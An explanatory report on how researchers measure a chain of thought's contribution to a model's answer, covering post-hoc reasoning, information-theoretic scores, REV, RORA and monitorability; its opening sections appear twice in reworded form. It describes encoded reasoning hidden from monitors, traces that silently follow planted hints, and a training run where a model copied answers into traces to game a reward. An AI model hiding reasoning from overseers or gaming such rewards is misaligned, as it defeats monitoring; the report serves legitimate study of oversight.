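# Measuring how much a chain of thought contributes to a model's answer

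## What a chain of thought could contribute

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text that a language model writes between a user's prompt and its final answer. It usually looks like working-out, such as a sum done in steps, a list of options with reasons for dropping each, or a plan written before a piece of code. Writing a trace raises a model's accuracy on many problems, and AI companies now train "reasoning models" to write long ones before answering. The trace is only sometimes the cause of the answer, although readers naturally assume it is. In other cases, the model would have given the same answer without it. Researchers try to measure how much the trace contributes, largely because developers now rely on traces to catch misbehaviour.

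### How a model gets from prompt to answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure draws one and adds it to the end, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. The model generates the trace this way, one token per run, and then generates the answer by the same procedure, with the prompt and the whole trace in its input.

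Let X be the prompt, Z the trace and A the answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, write the process as two draws:

Z ~ P(Z | X), then A ~ P(A | X, Z)

X appears in both, so the causal graph has one arrow from X to Z, one from Z to A, and one directly from X to A. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) start from the same graph in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. The direct arrow makes the trace's contribution hard to measure, because X can affect the answer without going through the trace. The order of the text rules out an arrow from the answer back to the trace, but it doesn't determine how strong the other arrows are. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that coming before the answer doesn't make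 the trace a cause of it.

The architecture of nearly all leading models gives us reason to expect the path through Z to matter on hard problems. These models are transformers, networks with a fixed stack of layers, and within a run information only moves up the stack. The bottom layers can therefore use an intermediate result from the top layers only after the model has written it out as a token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. They distinguish tasks that require a model to think out loud in this way from easier ones, where it tends to do so but doesn't have to.

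### One sum, four explanations

Lanham and colleagues give an example from AQuA, a collection of algebra word problems. In it, 30% of a fictional people called the Huhulians own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to choose, from five options, the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. In its trace, the model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3, got 0.072, and ended on option (D), 7.2%. This trace, or one very like it, is compatible with four different accounts of how the model reached its answer.

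The most obvious account is that the model reached its answer through the written steps. On this account, the model did not clearly favour any option after reading the prompt. Writing "24% of 30%" selected the operation, writing 0.072 stored the result, and the last step matched that result to an option. If an experimenter replaced 0.072 with another number, the answer should change to match.

The model might instead have reached 7.2% in its activations, the internal numbers it computes at each layer, before writing anything. In that case, it wrote out the multiplication because its training or the prompt called for steps, and it would have picked (D) even if the steps had been replaced with a blank. This is post-hoc reasoning, which is text that a model produces after its conclusion is inevitable. Liu and colleagues also count cases where a model arrives at its answer early in the trace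 and then argues backward from it. This wider definition is useful because a trace can start by working out the answer and then switch to justifying it.

A chain of thought can also contribute to the answer through something other than its apparent meaning. For example, a model might write bland sentences about television ownership, using a private code learned in training in which "thus" stands for multiplication and the number of commas stands for a digit. Liu and colleagues describe codes of both sorts, in the choice of words and in punctuation, spacing or capitals. Deleting this trace would make the answer worse, and so would rewording it with the meaning intact, because rewording destroys the code. This is called encoded reasoning, and it is a kind of steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent text. Korbak and colleagues consider it possible, but they expect that learning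 from human text pulls models towards using words in their ordinary senses. Anwar and colleagues describe current models' capacity for it as limited.

Finally, the length of the chain may have helped even if its words did not. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, and later passes can use activations from earlier ones. A model could in principle work out 0.24 × 0.3 across those positions while the visible text was a row of dots. Liu and colleagues call this unwritten reasoning internalised. Identical dots can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer, so they allow more calculations in parallel but not a longer sequence of calculations that depend on each other.

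Real traces may well mix these. A model could settle on the right operation internally and still need the page to hold the digits.

### Contribution and faithfulness

The contribution of a trace is how much it changes the probability or accuracy of the answer, compared with a stated baseline. An obvious baseline is the direct answer, which the model gives when made to respond without a trace. Contribution is different from faithfulness, which Lanham and colleagues, following Jacovi and Goldberg, define as whether a trace "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". An experimenter can estimate contribution by changing the trace and measuring the effect on the answer. Checking faithfulness directly would require independent information about the model's internal process, and Lanham and colleagues name the lack of it as a key limitation of their work.

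They point out that whether a trace contributes to the answer is a separate question from whether it is accurate. If the model did multiply 0.24 by 0.3 in its activations and then wrote down that calculation, the trace would be post-hoc and contribute nothing, but it would still be an accurate report. The model with the comma code depends heavily on its trace for its answer, even though the trace misdescribes how it got there. Still, a post-hoc trace deserves less trust, because its accuracy makes no difference to the answer.

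nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accused the research literature of running the two together. On his reading, the standard tests asked whether behaviour fits the graph X → Z → A, with no direct arrow, and labelled a model unfaithful when its answer depended on anything besides the trace. That graph isn't necessary for faithfulness. An earlier computation might determine the answer directly while the trace accurately transcribes the same computation, so that arrows run from it to both. Nor is the graph sufficient, since the answer could depend on the trace alone by way of a hidden message. The text would argue for (D) on one ground and pass along another in code.

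He also doubts that the property is desirable. Suppose an experimenter takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then returns control just as you have to complete a sentence about the main language of Paris. You could say "Italian", which is consistent but false, or "French", which is true but contradicts what you just heard yourself say. A model that answers "French" fails the test, though most users would prefer it to one that passes. I find no good reply to this objection when experimenters plant false statements in a trace.

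## What a chain of thought could contribute

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text a language model writes between a user's prompt and its final answer. It usually looks like working-out, such as a sum done in steps, a list of options with reasons for rejecting each, or a plan for a piece of code. Writing this text raises a model's accuracy on many problems, and AI companies now train "reasoning models" to write a lot of it before they answer. The text sometimes causes the answer, as readers tend to assume, but sometimes the model would have given the same answer without it. Researchers try to measure how much the text contributes, largely because developers have come to rely on traces to catch misbehaviour.

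### How a model gets from prompt to answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure draws one and adds it to the end, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. The model generates the trace this way, one token per run, and then generates its answer by the same procedure, with the prompt and the whole trace in its input.

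Let X be the prompt, Z the trace and A the answer. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, write the process as two draws:

Z ~ P(Z | X), then A ~ P(A | X, Z)

In a causal graph of the input X, the trace Z and the answer A, one arrow runs from X to Z, one from Z to A, and one directly from X to A. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) start from the same graph in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. The direct arrow makes the trace's contribution hard to measure, because the input can affect the answer without going through the trace. Since the trace is written before the answer, there can be no arrow from A back to Z, but this order doesn't establish how strong the other arrows are. As Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) noted in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*,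 coming before the answer doesn't by itself make the trace a cause of it.

The architecture of leading models gives a reason to expect the path through Z to matter on hard problems. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks with a fixed stack of layers, and within a run information moves only up the stack. The bottom layers can use an intermediate result from the top layers only after the model has written it out as a token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. The paper distinguishes these tasks, where a model *needs* to think out loud, from easier ones where it only tends to.

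### One sum, four explanations

Lanham and colleagues print an example from AQuA, a collection of algebra word problems. In the problem, 30% of a fictional people, the Huhulians, own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to choose from five options for the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. It wrote that 0.24 times 0.3 is 0.072 and ended on option (D), 7.2%. This chain of thought, or one very like it, is compatible with four quite different accounts of how the model reached its answer.

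The most obvious account is that the model used the written steps to reach its answer. On this account, no option was clearly the most likely after the model read the prompt. Writing "24% of 30%" selected the operation, writing 0.072 stored the result, and the last step matched that result to an option. If an experimenter replaced 0.072 with another number, the answer should change accordingly.

The model might instead have reached 7.2% in its activations, the internal numbers it computes at each layer, before it wrote a word. In that case, it wrote out the multiplication because its training or the prompt called for steps, and it would have picked (D) even if the steps had been replaced with a blank. Text that a model produces after its conclusion is inevitable is called post-hoc reasoning. Liu and colleagues also use the term for cases where a model arrives at its answer early in the trace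 and then reasons backward to justify it. This wider definition is useful because a trace can begin by working out the answer and then switch to justifying it.

A trace may also contribute to the answer through something other than its apparent meaning. For example, a model could write bland sentences about television ownership while using a private code, learned in training, in which "thus" stands for multiplication and the number of commas stands for a digit. Liu's group describes codes based on word choice and codes based on punctuation, spacing or capitals. Deleting such a trace would make the answer worse, and so would rewording it with the meaning intact, because rewording destroys the code. This is called encoded reasoning, a kind of steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside innocent text. Korbak and colleagues can imagine models doing this, but they expect that learning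 from human text pulls models towards using words in their ordinary senses. Anwar and colleagues describe current models' capacity for encoded reasoning as limited.

Finally, the number of tokens may help the model even if the words themselves don't. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, and later passes can use activations from earlier ones. A model could in principle work out 0.24 × 0.3 across those positions while the visible text was a row of dots. Liu and colleagues call this kind of unwritten reasoning internalised. It is limited because a row of identical dots can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer, so the extra tokens allow more calculations in parallel but not a longer sequence of dependent steps.

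Real traces may well mix these. A model could settle on the right operation internally and still need the page to hold the digits.

### Contribution and faithfulness

The contribution of a trace is how much it changes the probability or accuracy of the answer, compared with a stated baseline. An obvious baseline is the direct answer, which the model gives when an experimenter makes it respond without a trace. Faithfulness is a different property. Lanham and colleagues, following Jacovi and Goldberg, call a trace faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". An experimenter can estimate contribution by changing the trace and observing how the answer changes. Checking faithfulness directly would require an independent view of the model's internal process, and Lanham and colleagues name the lack of one as a key limitation of their work.

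The same paper points out that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning that isn't post-hoc can be unfaithful. If the model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 in its activations and then wrote down that calculation, the trace would be accurate but contribute nothing to the answer. With the comma code, the answer depends heavily on a trace that misdescribes how the model got there. A post-hoc trace still deserves less trust, because the answer would be the same whether or not the trace was accurate.

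In the LessWrong post *the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), nostalgebraist argued that the research literature had conflated the two. On his reading, the standard tests checked whether behaviour fits the graph X → Z → A, with no direct arrow from X to A, and labelled a model unfaithful when its answer depended on anything besides the trace. That graph isn't necessary for faithfulness, because an earlier computation might directly determine the answer and also produce a trace that accurately transcribes it. The graph isn't sufficient either, because the answer could depend on the trace alone through a hidden message. For example, the model could write one reason for (D) and encode a different one in the same text.

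He also doubts that the property is desirable. Suppose an experimenter takes control of your voice, makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and returns control just as you have to complete a sentence about the main language of Paris. You could answer "Italian", which is consistent with what you just said but false, or "French", which is true but contradicts it. A model that answers "French" fails the test, though most users would prefer it to one that passes. This is a serious objection to experiments that plant false statements in a trace. It has much less force against experiments that only delete text, since deletion adds no false statements.

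The comments under the post showed that the graph's Z is ambiguous. If Z means the literal string of tokens, then given the order of the text, the only open question is whether there is a direct arrow from X to A. But Z can also mean the considerations the string states, and something may influence the answer through the string without being one of those considerations.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured such an influence. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours an option the model had not chosen, and studied traces that never mention the hint. To measure the direct effect, they gave the model the hinted prompt with the trace it had written without the hint. To measure the indirect effect, they gave it the original prompt with the trace it had written under the hint. *Making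 Reasoning Matter* (2024) had earlier divided the influence of a problem in a similar way. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three question sets and was often about as large as the direct effect, so the hint worked partly through traces that didn't mention it.

Zaman and Srivastava would call such a trace incomplete rather than unfaithful. Their sorting of the traces was unreliable, because the judge model identified only 31% of those that mentioned the hint, so some traces classed as not mentioning it actually did. Two of their other tests did hold up on traces that contained none of the hint's words. But even if such a trace is only incomplete, it doesn't help a reader who wanted to find out about the professor.

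### What overseers need from a trace

It is now common for one language model to monitor another by reviewing an agent's actions, its trace or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute. If the trace carries no information beyond the prompt, it can't help the monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats this as the most acute way monitoring can fail.

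Anwar and colleagues prove that a useful trace must contain information about the answer, but that this isn't sufficient. A trace might reveal a lot about the code a model is about to write without revealing whether the model will cheat on the tests. They add that even a post-hoc trace can be informative. For example, if a trace opens by choosing (D) and then defends that choice for ten sentences, the opening reveals the answer even though the rest only argues for it.

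When a model can't do a task without a trace, a monitor can read at least some of the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that on other tasks a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence of safety, because the harmful reasoning could happen in the activations. Models can do more and more reasoning there. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction in a base model to better reasoning without a trace, and forecasts that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent. Taylor and colleagues, who test models before release, find that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

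### Probability, entropy and bits

Measuring a trace's contribution requires a unit. In an invented example using the same five options, the model assigns probability 0.5 to (D) and 0.125 to each of the others when it answers directly. With the trace in its input, it assigns 0.96 to (D) and 0.01 to each of the others.

One way to express the change is as a difference in log-probability. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and each doubling of a probability adds one bit. Option (D) goes from log₂ 0.5 = −1 to log₂ 0.96 ≈ −0.06, a gain of about 0.94 bits. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a long answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. However, a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 gains a full bit, more than (D) gained, even though the model still hardly ever gives that answer.

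Entropy describes the whole spread of probabilities instead of a single option:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, five equally likely options have about 2.32, and a certain outcome has zero. For the direct answer above, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 4 × 0.125 × 3 = 2 bits. With the trace it falls to about 0.32, so the trace removes about 1.68 bits of uncertainty. Mutual information is an average reduction of this kind. Entropy does not depend on which option is right, so a trace with an arithmetic error that put a probability of 0.96 on (C) would produce the same figure.

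The probability the model assigns to the correct answer without a trace also limits the gain. If the model had already given (D) a probability of 0.99 when answering directly, even a perfect trace could have added only about 0.015 bits to the log-probability of (D). On easy questions, even a trace with sound reasoning can therefore add almost nothing.

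## Measuring the contribution in bits

The gain in log-probability from a trace depends on the baseline. Researchers commonly compare the trace with either the direct answer or the set of other traces the model might have written, and these two baselines can give very different scores for the same trace.

### Two baselines

The comparison with other traces comes from information theory. The conditional mutual information between the answer and the trace, given the prompt, is

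I(A;Z|X) = H(A|X) − H(A|X,Z)

H(A|X) is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows the prompt but hasn't seen which trace the model wrote. H(A|X,Z) is what remains once they have seen it. Both are averages over prompts. The first term requires the probability of an answer across every trace the model could write:

p(A|X) = Σ p(Z'|X) p(A|X,Z')

Nobody can list every possible trace, so in practice researchers sample some. For a prompt x, a trace z and the answer a that followed it, Anwar and colleagues estimate the contribution of that one trace as

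log p(a|x,z) − log [(1/K) Σ p(a|x,zₖ)]

Here z₁ to z_K are K traces that the model wrote for the same prompt. Anwar's group, who developed the score as a training reward, use K = 16 and include z among the sixteen. The average therefore can't fall below one sixteenth of p(a|x,z), so no trace can score more than log₂ 16 = 4 bits. This limit doesn't matter for a question with five options, where the answer's entropy is at most 2.32 bits, but it could matter when the answer is a whole program.

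The direct-answer score replaces the average with a single probability:

log p(a|x,z) − log p(a|x, no trace)

The second term is the probability of the answer when an experimenter makes the model answer without reasoning first, which is not the same as p(A|X). A model trained to reason at length may have had little training in answering this way, so a low direct-answer probability can reflect an unfamiliar format as well as a need for the reasoning.

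### One trace, three scores

Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.25 when it answers directly and 0.99 after its chain of thought. The chain of thought adds log₂(0.99/0.25) ≈ 1.99 bits relative to answering directly.

Suppose we sample more traces for the same prompt. If they all reach the same answer and give it probability 0.99, the average probability is also 0.99 and the original trace adds nothing. If half of them reach a different answer and give the original one probability 0.01, the average is 0.5 and the original trace adds log₂(0.99/0.5) ≈ 0.99 bits.

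| Baseline | Probability of the answer under the baseline | Contribution of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.25 | 1.99 bits |
| Other traces, all reaching the same answer | 0.99 | 0 bits |
| Other traces, half reaching a different answer | 0.50 | 0.99 bits |

The trace is the same in every row. The direct-answer score is the sum of the score against other traces and the log of the ratio between the answer's average probability across traces and its direct-answer probability. When half the traces disagree, 0.99 of the 1.99 bits come from writing this trace instead of another, and 1.00 comes from writing any trace, which raised the answer's probability from 0.25 to an average of 0.5. When all the traces agree, the whole 1.99 bits come from writing any trace. The direct-answer score is therefore the one to use for judging whether the model needs to reason in text, while the score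 against other traces shows whether it mattered which text the model wrote.

A single trace can also score below zero. When half the traces favour each answer, the model gives the answer its trace disfavours about one time in a hundred. That answer's probability averages 0.5 across traces but is only 0.01 after this one, so the score is about −5.6 bits. Averaging over both kinds of outcome gives I(A;Z|X) ≈ 0.92 bits for this prompt, and this average can never be negative.

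### When the answer never varies

Entropy can't be negative, so I(A;Z|X) can't exceed H(A|X). If a model gives the same answer every time it sees a prompt, H(A|X) is zero and so is the mutual information. Under deterministic decoding, which always takes the most probable token, both are zero for every prompt because the prompt fixes the trace and the answer.

A model might get a long multiplication right every time with a trace and never without one. I(A;Z|X) would be zero bits for this model even though it needs the trace, whereas the direct-answer score would be large.

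This is a counterexample to a remark by Anwar and colleagues that the mutual information is positive if a trace is necessary for solving the task. That follows only if the answer also varies with the traces the model samples. A trace is necessary if the model would fail without it, but mutual information averages only over traces the model writes, and these usually don't include a blank one.

The gap probably did little harm in their own experiments, because the outputs varied. They sampled programs, formal theorem statements and answers to maths problems, and kept only maths questions that another model, Llama 3 8B, solved in at most a tenth of its attempts. But programs also vary in their variable names, and a bit of information about a name counts as much as a bit about whether the code works.

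It also makes comparisons between models hard to interpret. If the old model's traces were split evenly between answers and the new model's traces all reach the same one, the mutual information in the example falls from 0.92 bits to zero. The new model may depend on its trace just as much as the old one did and differ only in being more consistent.

A trace adds zero bits of information about the model's answer for a reader with unlimited computing power, who could work out the answer from the prompt alone. Anwar's group prove a limit on what a monitor can gain from a trace, and that limit applies to this kind of reader. They acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the computational advantages of reading a trace, which may be most of its value for any real reader.

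### Information that a limited reader can use

The same difficulty is greater for the correct answer, Y, than for the model's answer, A. The Huhulian problem already determines that 7.2% is correct, so given the prompt, there is no uncertainty about Y in Shannon's sense for a trace to remove. More generally, the data processing inequality states that computing on data can't increase its mutual information with anything else. Sampling the tokens at random doesn't change this, because the random draws carry no information about the correct answer. I(A;Z|X) can be positive only because the random choices the model makes while writing the trace can affect which answer it gives.

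Yet "0.072" on the page helps a reader who can't multiply. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces a measure that accounts for this kind of help. Its example is a message encrypted with a known public key. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the message, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with any fact about its contents. But the plain version is far more useful to any human or practical program, so decrypting the message creates usable information even though it creates no Shannon information.

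Their definition starts from a predictive family V, which is the set of predictors that the reader is allowed to use. Each predictor f takes some text, or no text, and returns a probability for each possible Y. The V-entropy is the lowest average surprise that any member of the family can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[X](Y)

V-information is the drop in V-entropy when the predictor receives the text:

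I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, this becomes ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, it depends on which variable is used to predict the other. For example, a limited reader may get much more information about a product from its two prime factors than about the factors from the product, because multiplying is easier than factoring. Text can also contain a lot of information about Y in a form too convoluted for the family to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this case for the internal representations of neural networks.

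For a trace, we want the information it adds to the prompt. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to cover this:

I_V(Z→Y|X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,Z)

Hewitt and colleagues were studying which grammatical properties a simple classifier could find in the layers of a network. The usual practice was to test the classifier on a layer alone and on a baseline alone, then subtract the baseline's score from the layer's. This penalises a layer for lacking information that the baseline already has. Hewitt and colleagues instead give the classifier the baseline both times and add the layer the second time. For reasoning, the predictor should likewise see the prompt both with and without the trace, so that the trace isn't penalised for not repeating the question.

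Suppose the predictors for the Huhulian problem can match a number to an option but can't multiply. Given only the prompt, they can do no better than assign each of the five options a probability of 0.2, which leaves 2.32 bits of uncertainty. Once the trace includes 0.072, they can pick (D) with near certainty. The trace has therefore added about 2.32 bits of usable information about the correct answer, but zero bits of Shannon information.

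Researchers usually take V to be all the settings of one kind of neural network. They train one copy to predict Y from the prompt and another to predict it from the prompt and the trace, then compare their errors on new examples. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate gets closer to the true value as the sample grows, and that a simpler family needs fewer examples. Subtracting the two log-probabilities on a single example gives a pointwise version. A negative value indicates that the model does better by ignoring the input, according to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026).

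The direct-answer score resembles pointwise V-information with the model itself as the only predictor. But V-information requires the best predictor in the family for each condition, and nobody has optimised the model to answer without a trace. Training a separate predictor for each condition meets this requirement, but the result then measures how useful the text is to the trained predictors, and the model that wrote the text may not have used it that way.

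### Text that restates the answer

All of these scores can be high just because the trace contains the answer. In the example where half the traces disagree, the sentence "The answer is (D)" could earn the full 0.99 bits without any reasoning if the model then gives (D) with probability 0.99. Anwar and colleagues note that mutual information can be positive because a trace includes excerpts from the output.

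They also tested whether a model would exploit it. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with mutual information as part of the reward. Under an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of traces contained at least two copies of the answer. The share was 55.1% when the prompt added that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and 26.0% when the prompt described the estimator and how to game it.

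Anwar's group reported no meaningful difference in the average score across the three prompts. They explain that copying an answer adds nothing to the score if the other sampled traces predict the same answer. This is correct, but it doesn't cover cases where the traces disagree. The average score was in fact about a quarter higher under the prompt that produced the most copying, but accuracy also rose from 81.6% to 91.3%, so copying may not be the reason.

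Researchers who evaluate written explanations, or rationales, met this problem earlier. A rationale may come from a person or from a model, before or after the answer, and the aim is usually to find out whether it explains the answer well. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, dealt with restatement by changing the baseline. For each question and answer, they construct a vacuous rationale, a sentence that joins the two and adds nothing. Asked where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The REV score of a rationale r, with b as the vacuous sentence and y as the answer, is

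log g[r,b](y) − log g′[b](y)

where g and g′ are two copies of the language model T5, one trained with the rationale and one without. A rationale that only repeats the answer should score about zero, because b already contains it.

On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with good human explanations, the human rationales had an average REV score of 0.79. On e-SNLI, where many of the explanations follow a template such as "A implies B", the average was 0.08. REV also ranked four sources of rationales for ECQA in the same order as human judges, while two older measures based on accuracy did not.

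Chen and colleagues then scored chains of thought from GPT-3 and from LaMDA, a Google model. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA had the slightly higher average score, 0.99 compared with 0.92. The scores for right and wrong answers were also close, especially for GPT-3, so a chain of thought can add a lot of information in favour of a wrong answer.

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out a weakness in the vacuous baseline. If b gives away the answer, g′ can predict y almost perfectly, so even an excellent rationale has nothing to add. REV also shows its evaluators only the sentence built from the original question, never the question itself. As a result, a "rationale" that simply repeated the question scored 0.436 in *RORA*'s test, more than the human rationales scored under REV on either of the paper's benchmarks.

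RORA leaves the question as the baseline and tries to make the evaluator ignore the parts of a rationale that leak the answer. First, a small model learns to guess the answer from the rationale alone. It is too weak to follow an argument, so the words it relies on are probably giveaways. A second model then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, producing versions of the data whose giveaways point to different answers. Finally, the evaluator trains on all the versions at once, with a penalty if it needs different settings to do well on each. The score is the evaluator's log-probability for the right answer minus that of a model that sees only the question.

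Jiang and colleagues tested this on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human rationale is that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people, and that people can ride horses. The leaky rationale is "The answer is True."

| Rationale | Conditional V-information | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
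| Human-written facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer joined in a sentence | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The answer alone scored 0.673 under plain conditional V-information, nearly all the uncertainty in an evenly balanced true-or-false question (0.693 in natural logarithms). REV also scored the bare answer above the human-written facts. Only RORA gave the facts about the same score with and without the answer attached, and scored both well above the empty rationales. Its scores for individual rationales correlated with human ratings at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. However, the size of RORA's scores depends on its settings. For example, a very heavy penalty pushes them all towards zero.

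RORA works well for judging explanations, but it is hard to apply to a trace that computes something. In the Huhulian trace, "0.072" is the result of the reasoning and also reveals the answer. Discounting it as a leak would remove the text that may have been most useful to the model, but a method that keeps it can't distinguish a number the model calculated in the trace from one it already had.

### Gains at each step

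A score for the whole trace doesn't show which steps matter. The log-probability gain divides up neatly, because the total is the sum of the changes after each step:

log p(a|x,z) − log p(a|x) = Σ [log p(a|x,z₁…zᵢ) − log p(a|x,z₁…zᵢ₋₁)]

Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) use gains of this kind in *RECEVAL*, a method for scoring chains of reasoning. They train T5 to predict the chain's own final answer, whether or not it is correct, and calculate how much pointwise V-information about that answer each step adds to the steps before it. A chain's score is the score of its least informative step.

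Prasad and colleagues compared human-written science arguments with versions to which they had added a useless step. Every step had a positive gain in 72.7% of the originals. The share fell to 36.4% when the extra step was a repetition, 35.3% when it was a paraphrase and 38.6% when it was irrelevant. The measure therefore responds to padding, but more than a quarter of the originals also had at least one step without a positive gain. This may be because a necessary step doesn't always make the answer more likely right away. For example, writing "24% of 30%" might not make (D) any more likely until the product appears on the next line. When they instead required a positive total for every three consecutive steps, 92.0% of the originals passed, but so did more than 80% of the padded versions.

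Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, use the correct answer Y in place of the model's own. They assume that each correctly executed step adds information about Y. Under their assumptions, if the model reaches an operation it never learned, neither that step nor any later one adds more. They define the information gain of step j as the mutual information between Y and the state of the reasoning after step j, given the state before it. To estimate it, they train a separate "supervisor" model to predict Y from the trace so far and measure how much the supervisor's error falls after each step.

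In one experiment, Llama 3 8B received two numbers x and y below 100,000 and had to compute 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. It got these right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time. The information gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027, which correctly identifies the final addition as the main problem. A rival method trains a classifier to predict, after each step, whether the final answer will be right. The classifier gave 0.24 at all three steps. Llama mostly failed when one number was large and the other small, so the classifier could probably predict failure from the prompt alone, and the steps didn't improve its prediction.

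The method was less reliable on single traces. In the Llama experiment, it flagged 51% of the wrong steps and 2% of the correct ones. In another experiment, Ton and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions to school maths problems in which every multiplication was wrong, and arranged the data so that subtraction also appeared only in solutions with wrong answers. The average gain was 0.026 for multiplication and about 1 for addition, subtraction and division, correctly identifying multiplication as the faulty operation. But on individual solutions, the method flagged 62% of the correct operations as well as 95% of the wrong ones. The published version of the paper adds experiments on PRM800K, a collection of maths solutions in which people marked each step as right or wrong.

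In the Llama experiment, Ton and colleagues measured how much easier each step made the problem for their supervisor model. They call this quantity mutual information, but it can't be Shannon information. The prompt contains x and y, which determine 3x + 2y, so the Shannon gain is zero at every step, whether the step is right or wrong. The quantity is usable information, and the results make good sense when read that way.

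Their score also doesn't measure contribution as this report uses the word. Suppose Llama adds the two numbers wrongly and copies the result into its final answer. The step has almost no gain because it doesn't help predict the correct answer, but it may have determined the answer the model gave. The low score here indicates a faulty step and isn't evidence that the model ignored it. Prasad's use of the predicted answer is better for studying contribution.

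### Faithful and efficient information

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, propose a way to divide up both the information that passes between steps and the information that reaches the answer. They first have a capable language model map the trace's logic. For each step Zᵢ, the map lists the smallest set Sᵢ of earlier steps needed to justify it. It also shows which steps lead to the final answer, directly or through other steps.

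The total they divide is

D = Σ I(Zᵢ; Z₁…Zᵢ₋₁ | X) + I(A; Z | X)

The last term is the mutual information from the start of this section, and the other terms are the same quantity computed for each step instead of the answer. Each term splits into two parts. For a step, the first part is I(Zᵢ; Sᵢ | X), the information from the earlier steps that justify it, and the second is the information the remaining earlier steps add once Sᵢ is known. They call the first part faithful, because the model's predictions depend on the text they should depend on according to the written logic, and the second part unfaithful. They also call information efficient if it goes into the answer or a step that leads to it, and inefficient if it goes into a step that doesn't lead to the answer.

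| Source of the information | Goes into a step that leads to the answer | Goes into a step that leads nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps that justify the step | Faithful, efficient | Faithful, inefficient |
| Other earlier steps | Unfaithful, efficient | Unfaithful, inefficient |

The unfaithfulness score is the unfaithful share of D, and the inefficiency score is the inefficient share. For an individual trace, both scores are calculated by comparing the model's predictions for each token given more or less of the earlier text.

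To test the first score, they gave models secret help. In one condition, they put the model's own earlier answer in the prompt, with a claim that an expert thought it correct and an instruction not to mention this. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the unfaithful share of the information going into the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 2.9% to 6.2% on the harder Omni-MATH-2. The share for the whole trace didn't rise. When the secret help was an outline of intermediate goals, the share for the whole trace rose instead, from 17.7% to 18.9% on MATH and from 26.0% to 32.8% on a set of questions that require combining several facts.

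The changes mostly went in the predicted directions, but they were small compared with the starting levels. Even with no secret help, about a fifth of the information in these traces was scored as unfaithful. Some of that could be harmless, such as a step that takes its wording or notation from an earlier one it doesn't logically need, and some could come from mistakes in the map. The rise after the expert's endorsement is also ambiguous, because the score is a ratio. If a hint in the prompt makes the answer easier to predict without the trace, the faithful part may shrink, which would raise the unfaithful share even if the model used no more undisclosed information.

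A more basic limit on what "unfaithful" can mean here is that D leaves out anything the model works out directly from the prompt, because every term in D is conditional on the prompt. If a model had settled on answer (D) before writing the trace, the trace would provide almost no information about the answer, faithful or unfaithful. The score would then have little information to divide and wouldn't reliably mark the trace as post-hoc.

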